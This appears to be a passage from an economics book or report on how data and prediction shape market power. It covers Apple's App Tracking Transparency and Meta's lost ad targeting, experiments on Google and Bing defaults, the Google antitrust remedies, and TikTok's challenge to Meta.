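Meta can see who looked at an ad and who clicked it, but to train a model that predicts purchases, it also needs to know who bought something. The purchase usually happens in a shop's own app or on its website, so the shop has to report it to Meta. It does so through a few lines of code on its website, called a pixel, or a similar component in its app.

*Privacy Regulation and Targeted Advertising* (Aridor and Che, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees a Nike ad on Facebook, taps it and buys the shoes in Nike's app. Before 2021, Nike could report the sale to Meta along with the phone's Identifier for Advertisers, or IDFA, a code that apps on the phone could read. Meta matched the code to the person who had seen the ad and recorded that the ad had led to a sale.

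Apple had offered the IDFA since 2012, with an opt-out setting. The new rule, App Tracking Transparency or ATT, reversed the default. An app now has to show a standard message: "Allow [app name] to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites?" The original buttons were "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the person refuses, the app gets a string of zeros instead of the IDFA. Apple also banned the obvious ways around the rule (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*). Apps may not reward people for agreeing or withhold features from those who refuse. They may not identify a phone by its technical characteristics, and they need permission to track people across companies by email address or phone number, even in scrambled form.

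Meta had used offsite data both as evidence about people's interests and as the outcome its models learned to predict. Suppose 2,000 people click an ad and 100 of them buy, a conversion rate of 5 per cent. If Meta can't match 80 of the buyers to their clicks, it sees only 20 purchases. A model that treated everyone else as a non-buyer would learn a rate of 1 per cent. Meta could correct the average by multiplying by five, but it wouldn't know which of the other 1,980 people had also bought. The average would also be less reliable, because a count of 20 typically varies by about 22 per cent by chance, compared with about 10 per cent for a count of 100.

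For people who had refused tracking, Meta replaced recorded purchases with statistical estimates called modelled conversions, according to Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*. These estimates help an advertiser judge a whole campaign, but they contain less information about which individuals responded.

### How many people refused

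Early press reports said that 80 to 85 per cent of the people who saw the message refused tracking. Aridor and Che cite a later industry report of refusal rates as high as 66 per cent. PPC Land (2026) reports that 11 to 15 per cent agreed soon after the launch and 38 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The second figure is an industry average from the measurement firm Adjust. The figures differ partly because they come from different times, and perhaps also because some counts include people who never see the message because they have used a setting that refuses every app at once.

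Kraft and colleagues, whose work Rijo cites, estimated that the share of US iPhone users whom apps could track fell from 72.6 per cent to 17.9 per cent, a drop of about three-quarters. Tracking on Android phones continued as before.

### Online shops before and after the rule

Aridor and colleagues followed 2,220 advertisers from September 2020 to October 2022. The average cost of a recorded conversion on Meta jumped by about 25 per cent roughly six weeks after Apple's rule took effect, as many people were installing the new iPhone software, and rose by about 50 per cent overall. But these figures don't show whether Meta's ads were producing fewer sales or Meta was merely recording fewer of them.

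Clicks on ads don't have this problem, because they happen inside Meta's apps. The researchers compared two kinds of campaign run by the same advertisers, one set to find buyers and the other set to find people who would click. Only the first kind relied on purchase records from outside. After ATT, its click-through rate fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the second kind, or 37 per cent of the starting rate of 1.4 per cent.

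The 37 per cent fall is relative to campaigns aimed at clicks, and the absolute fall seems to have been much smaller. In the earlier version of the study, Aridor and Che found that the click-through rate of campaigns aimed at sales fell by only 7.7 per cent from its previous level. The two calculations use different sets of advertisers, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the 37 per cent came from an improvement in the click campaigns. If that improvement came from Meta's models getting better in general, the relative figure is a fair measure, since both kinds of campaign would have improved without ATT. If the click campaigns improved because the sales campaigns had become weaker competitors in the auction, the relative figure overstates the damage. Click-through rate is also an indirect measure of how well a sales campaign works.

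In response, the firms that had relied most on Meta shifted about 5 per cent of their ad budgets to Google, whose search ads depend less on tracking, and almost none to TikTok.

To find out whether the shops lost sales, the researchers split a separate set of 1,801 online retailers into two halves by how much of their revenue had come from people arriving through Facebook or Instagram. They then compared the halves for 18 months after the launch. In the 2024 draft, the half that depended more on Meta lost 39 per cent of its revenue relative to the other half. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, the final version published in *Management Science*, gives a range of 8 to 40 per cent, depending on the method, and finds that smaller firms bore most of the loss.

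The upper end, a loss of 40 per cent, is hard to believe. In the 2024 data, the average retailer got only 4 per cent of its revenue from visitors arriving through Meta's apps, and the median retailer about 1 per cent. Those shares understate Meta's role, since someone may discover a shop on Instagram and return later through a search engine. Even so, a 40 per cent loss would mean that Meta had generated many times the sales it appeared to bring in. The end of lockdowns is another possible cause. Revenue in the two halves had moved similarly before April 2021, but young online brands that advertised on Instagram may have suffered more than others when customers returned to physical shops.

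The evidence on who stopped buying is more persuasive. Among 222 shops on Shopify, a platform for online stores, those that depended more on Meta lost 28.5 per cent of their orders from new customers relative to the others. Orders from existing customers fell by less, and the fall was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if targeting mainly helps shops find new customers, and it fits the eBay evidence, in which regular customers kept buying without search ads.

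### An experiment inside Meta

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) used a randomised experiment to separate the effect of losing tracking data from the effects of the pandemic. For one week in autumn 2021, the researchers studied 70,909 live Facebook and Instagram campaigns that were seeking buyers. In each campaign, they set aside two groups, each with 5 per cent of the audience and budget. Meta continued to target likely buyers in the first group. In the second, it targeted people likely to click, as it might have to if it could not see purchases. The researchers withheld the campaign's ads from a random tenth of each group and compared those people with the rest to measure how many extra customers the ads gained.

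Most of these experiments were far too small to be informative on their own. In the median experiment, only seven of the people who could see the purchase-seeking ads made a purchase. The researchers therefore pooled all 70,909 experiments to estimate how the true effects varied across campaigns.

| Advertisers | Extra customers per $1,000 when looking for buyers | Customers lost by looking for clicks | Cost of each extra customer | Increase |
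|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.2 | 6.2 | $38.16 to $49.93 | 31% |
| Lower half by past spending | 80.9 | 17.6 | $12.37 to $15.82 | 28% |
| Upper half by past spending | 13.5 | 3.8 | $74.06 to $103.03 | 39% |

The figures are medians, and each increase combines the median campaign with the median loss, which may come from different advertisers. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022), a widely quoted earlier draft, put the rise at 37 per cent, from $43.88 to $60.19.

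Whether small advertisers were hurt more than large ones depends on the measure. Small advertisers lost more than four times as many customers per $1,000 spent on ads, but their ads had been much more effective to begin with. The cost of gaining a customer rose by a larger percentage for large advertisers. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute comparison and conclude that losing offsite data hurts small firms more.

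The benefit of purchase data seemed to last. Six months later, the researchers looked at another week of purchases by the same people. The median cost of each extra customer still buying then was $112.69 with the original targeting, and would have been about 37 per cent higher with ads aimed at clicks. But around a tenth of the campaigns would have gained more customers by aiming at clicks. The researchers think Meta's purchase model may have been picking people there who would have bought anyway.

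Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study, and one of them owned Meta shares. The company could check the paper for confidential information but could not block publication over its findings. The result suited Meta, which benefits from evidence that privacy rules hurt small businesses, but random assignment leaves much less room for bias.

The experiment differs from ATT in several ways, some of which raise its estimate while others lower it. In the experiment, Meta could still use offsite data as evidence about people's interests, so losing all of it might have done more damage. On the other hand, the test used a simpler click model than Meta's normal one, which made purchases cost about 10 per cent more. Under ATT, Meta also kept looking for buyers, using modelled conversions, and it lost data only on iPhone users who refused tracking. The experiment also measures the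 effect of one advertiser changing its targeting alone. If all advertisers lost the data together, ad prices would change too.

The median campaign lost nearly a quarter of the extra customers its ads brought in when Meta stopped optimising ads for purchases. The largest recent gain Meta has reported from new models was a 15.7 per cent increase in recorded conversions on Facebook, though that figure includes sales the ads may not have caused. Information about outcomes therefore seems to be worth at least as much as a very successful update to its models.

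A model needs purchase records to learn to find buyers, and those records are useful only if the model can learn from them. Removing either could ruin Meta's targeting, so the losses from removing each need not add up to 100 per cent. We therefore can't give data a quarter of the credit and the algorithm the rest. Both studies measured the value of data to a company that already had excellent prediction software. Neither tested what would happen if Meta kept the data and used a much worse algorithm.

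### Meta's lost revenue and its recovery

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company on the order of $10 billion that year. Meta had some reason to blame Apple rather than its own products. Annual accounts from Meta and Alphabet allow a rough check on Wehner's figure. Meta's advertising revenue fell by only about 1 per cent in 2022, its first full-year fall since the company went public.

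| Advertising revenue | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $84.2 billion | $114.9 billion | $113.6 billion |
| Google | $146.9 billion | $209.5 billion | $224.5 billion |

Google also slowed sharply, although it depended much less on the IDFA. Its revenue growth rate fell by 35 percentage points between 2021 and 2022, and Meta's fell by 38. If Meta had slowed only as much as Google, its 2022 revenue would have been about $2.6 billion higher. But that comparison understates ATT's effect, because ATT was already holding Meta back in the second half of 2021. From 2020 to 2022, Google's revenue grew by 53 per cent and Meta's by 35 per cent. If Meta had grown as fast as Google over those two years, its 2022 revenue would have been about $15 billion higher.

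Wehner's $10 billion falls between the two, but neither estimate isolates ATT. Comparing Meta with Google roughly accounts for the causes they shared: the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping, advertisers' worries about inflation, and a strong dollar that reduced the value of foreign sales. It doesn't account for competition from TikTok for Instagram's viewers, or for Meta's promotion of Reels, its own short videos, which then earned less per minute than its older feeds. Each dollar that moved from Meta to Google because of ATT also widens the gap twice, by lowering Meta's revenue and raising Google's.

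Ad prices don't show whether targeting got worse either. In 2022 Meta showed 18 per cent more ads than the year before, at an average price 16 per cent lower. Advertisers would pay less if targeting had got worse, but average prices also fall when a company adds a lot of cheap ad space, as Meta did in Reels.

Meta's advertising revenue grew again in 2023, reaching $131.9 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was more than half the total for all of 2022. Revenue grew without Meta recovering most of the lost identifiers. In early 2026, an average of 62 per cent of people were still refusing tracking, according to Adjust.

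Meta found several partial substitutes. Besides modelling the missing conversions, it encouraged advertisers to send sales records directly from their own servers. Apple's definition of tracking also covers this if a shop uses it to follow someone who has refused, but Apple can't easily see what two companies' servers exchange. Meta also opened shops inside its apps, where it can observe purchases itself. Finally, it built the larger ad models that now learn from long histories of behaviour on Facebook and Instagram.

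Meta doesn't publish how much each of these contributed. A bigger audience and more ads per person also increased revenue, so the recovery doesn't prove that better models replaced the missing data. It does show that a company with billions of users, a large stock of its own data and the money to rebuild its systems could withstand the loss of one valuable input. A small ad network that relied entirely on tracking people across other companies' apps had far fewer ways to make up for that loss.

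### Apple's control of the phone

Meta was much better than Apple at predicting who would buy something, but that gave it no say over the rule. Apple announced ATT in June 2020, postponed it that September after developers and advertisers objected, and then went ahead. An app that didn't show the message could not stay in the App Store. Meta could comply or leave the iPhone, and leaving would have cost it far more than losing the data. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite an estimate that the big advertising platforms together lost more than $140 billion in market value after the launch.

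Apple controlled something Meta's algorithm depended on, so it didn't need a better algorithm. It only had to change the default, not forbid tracking. An app that could once track anyone who hadn't found the setting to turn tracking off now had to persuade each person to agree.

Apple has a commercial interest in the rule because it sells its own ads in the App Store and in its News and Stocks apps. It targets them with data from its own services. It doesn't use the IDFA or combine data across companies, so it argues that ATT doesn't apply to these ads. Since September 2021, it has asked for permission through a separate message. Critics quoted in The Next Web's *Apple bows to Germany and rewrites its tracking-consent rules* see ATT as a commercial tool as much as a privacy measure.

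Apple's gains are harder to measure than Meta's losses. In October 2021 the *Financial Times*, citing the measurement firm Branch, reported that Apple's App Store ads accounted for 58 per cent of iPhone app downloads that followed a click on an ad, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. These figures probably overstate Apple's gain, because ATT also made it harder to trace downloads to other companies' ads. Apple has since extended its advertising to Maps.

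Apple could also gain if developers switched from advertising to charging users, since it often takes a commission on payments but generally gets no share of an app's ad revenue. A study by the economist Reinhold Kesler found little sign of such a switch, according to PPC Land. Over four years, ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points compared with apps in Google's store, or about 7 apps in 10,000.

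### The European competition cases

European competition authorities objected more to how Apple applied its privacy rule than to the rule itself. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, finding that the system was needlessly complicated and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million that December over what JURIST's *Italy fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025) calls a "double consent" requirement. Developers already had to ask for consent under data protection law, and Apple made them ask again in Apple's own words.

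Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in a preliminary assessment in February 2025 that Apple might be illegally favouring its own services. The authority thought the message asking for consent in other companies' apps steered people towards refusing, with its warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", while Apple's own message used the term "personalised advertising" and steered them towards agreeing.

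The German case ended in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's reasoning but agreed to neutral wording, more space for developers to explain why they want the data, and a way to combine the two requests for consent. An independent trustee will monitor the arrangement for seven years. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that Apple defended the old message as clear and effective and said that German data protection authorities agreed.

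The German agreement binds Apple only in Germany, but its effects extend across the European Union. Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, reports that from iPhone software version 27.2 the new message will be compulsory in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania and optional in the rest of the EU. The word "track" disappears from Apple's sample text, and the second button becomes "Reject". Apps across the EU will also be able to ask again a year after someone refuses.

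More people may agree to tracking when they see the new message, but the Bundeskartellamt says that raising the consent rate is not its aim and that publishers must accept whatever rate results. Apple still decides when an app has to ask, and if a user refuses, the app will still receive a string of zeros.

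## Why Google dominates search

Apple's control of the iPhone also earns it money from Google. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) puts Google's share of the world's web searches at about 90 per cent. It is not obvious why Google pays so much to be the default if nearly everyone would choose it anyway.

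One explanation for Google's share of searches is that its results are better. Another is that most browsers and phones use Google by default and many people never change it. Habit may also matter, since someone who has used Google for twenty years may have little idea what Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is like. Google also has data that its rivals lack. Each time someone types a query and clicks a result, the search engine records some evidence about which pages answer that query. The engine with the most users collects the most evidence, which may improve its results and attract still more users.

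These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on how much prediction matters. Ranking search results is a prediction problem, because the software has to estimate from a few words which pages a person wants. Google may lead because it does this better than its competitors. But if defaults and habit matter more, a company with a worse ranking system and the same contracts might have done nearly as well.

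### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott and his co-authors recruited American desktop users in March and April 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who searched often enough, consistently used one search engine and stayed in the two-month study until the end. About 96 per cent of them used Google and the rest used Bing. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups.

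| Group of Google users | What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | about 1% |
| Active choice | Made them choose a default search engine | 2.5% |
| Paid trial | Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose | 22% |
| Changed default | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | about 40% |

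People in the active-choice group got step-by-step help with their browser settings, so they were unlikely to stay on Google just because switching was hard or they forgot to do it. Only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. When Bing users got the same choice, 14 per cent switched to Google.

In the paid trial, 58 per cent of those offered $10 to switch to Bing did so. Two weeks later, the people who had switched had to choose again with no money at stake, and 33 per cent kept Bing. In a later survey of those who stayed with Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it. Respondents could give both reasons, so the experiment can't fully separate learning about quality from forming a new habit.

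Offering people $1 to use Bing was enough to give it 31 per cent of searches during the two weeks, which suggests that many people hardly care which engine they use. But offering $25 raised Bing's share only to 74 per cent, so others care a lot.

In the group with the changed default, 81 per cent accepted the $10. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Bing's share of their searches fell to 66 per cent after a week and 60 per cent after two weeks, but was still 46 per cent after two months. Among people still using Bing, 38 per cent said they did so because they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

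The experiment also tested how people respond to badly ranked results. For half of the people offered $10, the extension reversed the order of results on each page of Bing, so the best links came last. Clicks on the top link fell from about 24 per cent of searches to 8 per cent, and people rated Bing's quality lower than those who saw the normal order. Yet after the trial Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Before trying Bing, Google users had expected its links to be almost as bad as the reversed version.

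### What would change Google's share

To work out what different policies would do, Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate a model of how people choose. For people who use Chrome, Google's own browser, the model gives

Bing's share = (1 − *φ*) × *S*

where *φ* is the fraction of people who never consider changing the default. *S* is the fraction of the others who would pick Bing, given what they believe about its quality and the trouble of switching. The researchers put *φ* at 34 per cent and the cost of switching at less than one cent.

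Bing's share among Chrome users is about 1.3 per cent. If they all knew Bing as well as they would after using it for two weeks, 18 per cent would prefer it. But 34 per cent of those users would never switch, so Bing's share would be 0.66 × 18, or about 12 per cent. If everyone had to choose a search engine but their beliefs about Bing stayed the same, its share would be less than 3 per cent. The Chrome default therefore protects Google mainly by keeping people from trying Bing, and much less by retaining people who already want to leave.

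The next table applies the model to the whole US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only competitors. The last column estimates how much better or worse off the average user would be.

| Change | Bing's share | Value to each user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | – |
| Chrome users must choose when they install the browser | 12% | +$0.07 |
| Bing gets all of Google's search data | 11% | +$0.01 |
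| Everyone is attentive and well informed, and switching is free | 24% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users must choose | 26% | +$0.06 |

Removing every friction would more than double Bing's share, but Google would still have 76 per cent. Most of Google's desktop share therefore seems to come from people who would prefer it even after trying Bing. That preference includes anything people like about Google, such as its page layout and extra features like weather reports, so it doesn't measure only how well Google predicts.

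Making Bing the default everywhere would change market share the most, but it would leave many people with a search engine they dislike and never get round to changing. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then letting people choose would avoid most of that harm, although regulators might find this hard to implement.

The participants were paid survey-takers who were younger, better educated and better off than the average American adult. The experiment left out phones, where switching may be harder. The model assumes that Google and Bing would not change their products in response to a new policy, and that people would not share their impressions of a search engine with friends.

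The researchers have ties to both Google and Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data for the study. Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. In a ProMarket article, the researchers say Microsoft had no right to review the paper. Allcott and Gentzkow have since filed a brief in the appeal over Google's search monopoly, and their co-author Salz joined a separate one.

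### How much more data improves the results

To estimate what data is worth, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. They estimate that going from one search to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point each time the number of searches doubles.

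If Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise only from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. The experiment had already suggested that people respond weakly to the quality of results, and most Google users would not notice the improvement because they don't use Bing. Data sharing therefore has almost no effect in the table. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It extrapolates from new search terms to all searches and assumes that extra data affects clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order.

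A smaller search engine may have much more to gain from more user data. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German company that wanted to offer more privacy than Google. In April 2020 Cliqz ran 5,000 queries repeatedly with the same algorithm, varying the share of its past click records that it used from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Assessors then rated the results for 493 of those queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

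Cliqz's results for popular queries stopped improving once it used about 20 per cent of its data, but its results for rare queries were still improving even when it used all its data. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74 per cent of searches. Cliqz roughly matched Google and Bing on popular queries and did much worse on rare ones. This suggests its algorithm was good enough when it had the data, though Google's algorithm may also be especially good at rare queries.

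Both studies can be right. Bing already has a great deal of data, so Google's would add little. Cliqz had so little that it could have doubled its data many times over. A lack of data may therefore stop a new search engine from becoming as good as Bing, but it may not explain why Bing remains so far behind Google. Klein and colleagues don't know whether more data would have made Cliqz as good as Google. They consider data sharing necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

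Users' search histories could add to Google's advantage. Using records from Yahoo, Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found that a search engine with more data on each user learns more efficiently from other users. Studies that measure only the number of searches may therefore underestimate the benefits of size.

### The search case and its remedies

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over search in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He found that Google was spending $26 billion a year, about an eighth of its 2021 advertising revenue, to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones.

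Mehta also considered Google's internal experiments, which indicated that a significant fall in the quality of its results would not cost it much revenue. This fits the test with the upside-down results on Bing, and is probably the most direct evidence of how little Google's short-term revenue depends on the quality of its results. It doesn't show that Google could neglect quality for years, because worse results would eventually give rivals a chance to win over its users.

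Google pays its partners a share of its advertising revenue, so it also pays for searches by people who would have chosen it anyway. The $26 billion therefore doesn't measure how many users Google would lose without the defaults. Google also benefits because no rival gets the default and the chance to show people what its own results are like.

Google argues in its appeal brief that it won "fair and square". MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports that, according to Google, Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most advertising revenue. If revenue influenced their choice, ad prediction indirectly helped Google become the default by increasing the revenue it could share. Suppose Google earns $40 from a thousand searches and offers a browser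 company half. A rival that earns $20 from the same searches would have to hand over all of it to match the offer.

In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive deals but refused to ban payments for default placement. He cited growing competition from AI and the harm a ban would do to partners such as Apple. Google must also share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results. The remedies last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*.

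The experiment's estimates suggest that sharing data would hardly help Bing, though the Cliqz results suggest that it could help a smaller company. A ban on payments for default placement might also have had less effect than the model predicts for making Bing the default everywhere. Google owns Chrome and could stay the default there without paying, and Apple might have kept Google as the default in Safari because Apple's customers like it.

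Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to reverse the whole verdict. According to MLex (2026), the government argues that Mehta made "one legal error" by rejecting the payment ban without deciding whether competition could recover without it. The two sides jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date by 21 October, when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

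### The advertising-technology case

A separate case concerns ads on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news article, the publisher uses a program called an ad server to choose the ad for each space. The ad server can request bids from an exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, which it acquired when it bought DoubleClick. It also owns the leading exchange, AdX, and a tool through which many advertisers bid.

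Google tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. A publisher that wanted real-time bids from AdX had to use DFP. Suppose a news site earns $3.00 per thousand ads with those bids and $2.50 without them. A rival ad server would have to be worth at least 50 cents more per thousand ads to make up the difference, so the site might stay with DFP even if it thought the rival was better software.

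In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges. In a passage that Vaheesan quotes, she found that publishers had used DFP, Google's ad server, "not because they viewed it as a superior product" but because Google controlled AdX, its ad exchange. She didn't explain in the ruling how AdX first became so important to publishers, and good ad prediction may well have helped. But Google then used AdX to get customers for DFP, which it could have done even if DFP had been mediocre.

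In an order released in September 2026, Brinkema refused the government's request to make Google sell parts of this business. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026), she instead ordered Google to make AdX send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and to make both AdX and DFP work with Prebid, open-source software for running such auctions. Google must also share data and stop favouring its own products in bidding. Google had appealed by late October, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. US enforcers have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, including the case against Meta.

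Google earns less than an eighth as much from advertising on partner sites as it does from Search and its other properties. The ties between AdX and DFP therefore explain rather little about its total revenue, although they explain a lot about its power over publishers.

### How Google won its users, kept them and earns from them

Google's early success is the best evidence that skill at ranking can bring power. In the late 1990s it was a newcomer competing with AltaVista, HotBot, Lycos and others that already had users. It overtook them with a clean page and excellent results. Even Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, says that Google captured the market by making a better product. Defaults and a larger store of data can't explain how Google first caught up with its rivals.

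Google has kept those users through more than good results. In the experiment's model, frictions account for 13 percentage points of Google's 89 per cent share of the US desktop market, or about 15 per cent of its searches there. That may understate how much the defaults have helped Google over the long run, because the model holds most aspects of each search engine's quality fixed. With more users and revenue, Bing or a new company might have invested more and become a stronger rival.

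Google's revenue per search depends on a different set of predictions, the estimated click rates it uses to rank ads. It also depends on how many alternatives advertisers have, and Mehta's finding of a monopoly in search text ads suggests they have few good ones. Google's accounts don't separate revenue from people who prefer Google and revenue from people who never changed a default. If both groups brought in the same amount per search, removing the frictions would cost Google about 15 per cent of its US desktop search revenue. A better ad model can raise revenue from both groups.

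## Friends, recommendations and the rise of TikTok

Facebook's original advantage was a network effect among friends. A new search engine can be useful to its first user, but a new social network can't, because that person has nobody to talk to. Suppose a rival signs up 2 per cent of Americans, or nearly 7 million people, and friends join at the same rate as everyone else. Someone with 200 friends on Facebook would find about four of them on the new app. She has little reason to move until most of the others do, and they are in the same position.

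Google launched its own social network, Google+, in 2011. *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) cites qualitative research which found that people's experience of Google+ depended heavily on how active their network was, and that too few people were on it. The document summarizes the evidence that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, presented against Meta. Google had money, a huge audience for its other products and great skill at prediction, but it couldn't get people's friends to move. It closed Google+ to consumers in 2019.

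### Buying Instagram and WhatsApp

The switch from computers to phones gave newcomers a better chance. Instagram launched in October 2010 as a phone app for sharing photos and had almost 19 million registered users within fifteen months. Users saw photos from accounts they followed, so personalised recommendation can't explain its early growth.

Facebook tried to build a photo app to compete with Instagram, but the work ran late. Early in 2012 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Instagram could be "very disruptive to us" if it grew large, and he saw buying it partly as a way to neutralise a potential competitor. That April Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion, twice what investors had valued it at that month. In 2014 it bought the messaging app WhatsApp for about $19 billion. The FTC argues that WhatsApp could have turned its users' phone contacts into a social network,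 or that a rival could have bought it to do so.

Zuckerberg's emails are good evidence of his motives, but they can't show what Instagram would have become on its own. Path and Picplz, two similar apps from the same period, never attracted many users. The case about WhatsApp is even more speculative, since it had not built a social network. The FTC allowed both purchases at the time. If the purchases protected Facebook, it was because Facebook had the money to buy companies that had attracted users by other means, and its prediction software contributed little.

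### An app that didn't need friends

TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, launched in the United States in 2018. Its main feed, the For You page, shows videos from strangers, so a new user doesn't need friends on the app. The software learns from what each person does, including how many seconds they watch before swiping. Short videos supply this evidence quickly. Half an hour of fifteen-second clips gives the software 120 reactions, compared with three from ten-minute videos.

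TikTok had about 93 million monthly users in the United States in September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the ruling in the FTC's case against Meta. American users spent over 70 per cent of their time in the app on the For You page. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had installed TikTok were spending 17 to 26 per cent less time on Facebook as a result.

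TikTok attracted people by offering something to do that didn't depend on their friends. Fewer than a tenth of its users import their phone contacts, and users spend only about 1 per cent of their time on the app in its Friends tab. TikTok still has a network effect, because creators want a large audience and viewers want plenty of videos. But this effect locks people in less tightly than a network of friends does, because a creator can post the same video on several apps, and a viewer can try a new app without persuading anyone else to join.

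### Money, music and the short-video format

ByteDance also spent heavily. In 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app already popular with American teenagers, reportedly for up to $1 billion, and it moved those users to TikTok the following year. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance spent nearly $1 billion on advertising in 2018. It could afford to because its Chinese apps brought in billions of dollars and investors put in another $3 billion that year. Licences from record companies let people set their videos to well-known songs.

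None of these advantages seems to have been enough without good recommendations. Twitter owned Vine, an app for six-second videos, and announced its closure in 2016. Facebook launched Lasso, a close copy of TikTok with licensed music, in November 2018 and shut it in July 2020. Facebook had plenty of money to support Lasso, but promoted it far less than ByteDance promoted TikTok. The music may also have mattered less once TikTok was established. Universal, the largest record company, withdrew its songs for about three months in 2024, and TikTok carried on without them.

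Conditions had also improved for all video apps. The district court found that the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 91 per cent in 2024, while mobile data became faster and cheaper. Many people's lists of Facebook friends were out of date, and they were sharing more in private messages and less in public posts.

These causes worked together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Most plausibly, Musical.ly and the advertising supplied the first few million viewers, whose behaviour trained the software, and the recommendations then kept people using the app. Advertising can get someone to install an app, but it can't easily get them to open it every day for years.

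### Reels and Shorts

TikTok had been in the American market for about two years when Meta added Reels, its version of TikTok's feed, to Instagram in 2020. Meta added Reels to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube brought its own version, Shorts, to the United States in March of that year. TikTok later told Australian regulators that the three were virtually indistinguishable and that this was deliberate.

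Unlike Lasso, Reels started with an enormous audience, because Meta put it in every tab of an app that people already used. To measure the effect, Meta withheld Reels from a control group of Instagram users. People who had Reels spent 48 per cent more time on Instagram and opened it over 10 per cent more often. That is far more than Meta's published ranking improvements achieved. But Reels gave people a new kind of video as well as software to choose it, so the 48 per cent increase wasn't due to prediction alone.

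Friends' posts mattered less than Facebook's history suggests. In another test Facebook showed some people 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less, and neither group's time on the app changed much. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, viewing friends' content. But the test changed the number of friends' posts only slightly, so it can't show what would happen if people's friends left altogether or if private messaging disappeared.

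Meta spent about $4 billion in 2024 on Reels, its copy of TikTok. It also gave up some advertising revenue at first because it showed fewer ads on Reels than in its older feeds. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that Reels earned more than $50 billion a year.

TikTok kept its audience after rivals adopted its format. Some usage data from early 2025 show Americans and Canadians spending more time on TikTok than on either Facebook or Instagram. Meta's share of the time Americans spent on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and the small network MeWe fell from 58 per cent in 2022 to 54 per cent in 2025, though the two estimates come from opposing experts and may not be fully comparable. TikTok's recommendations made it a serious rival to Meta, but they weren't enough to displace a company that could copy the product and show it to billions of people.

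### FTC v. Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, claiming that the company had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to preserve a monopoly, and asked the court to separate them from Facebook. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left only Snapchat and MeWe as competitors to Facebook and Instagram. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. He found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market because people readily used them in place of Meta's apps.

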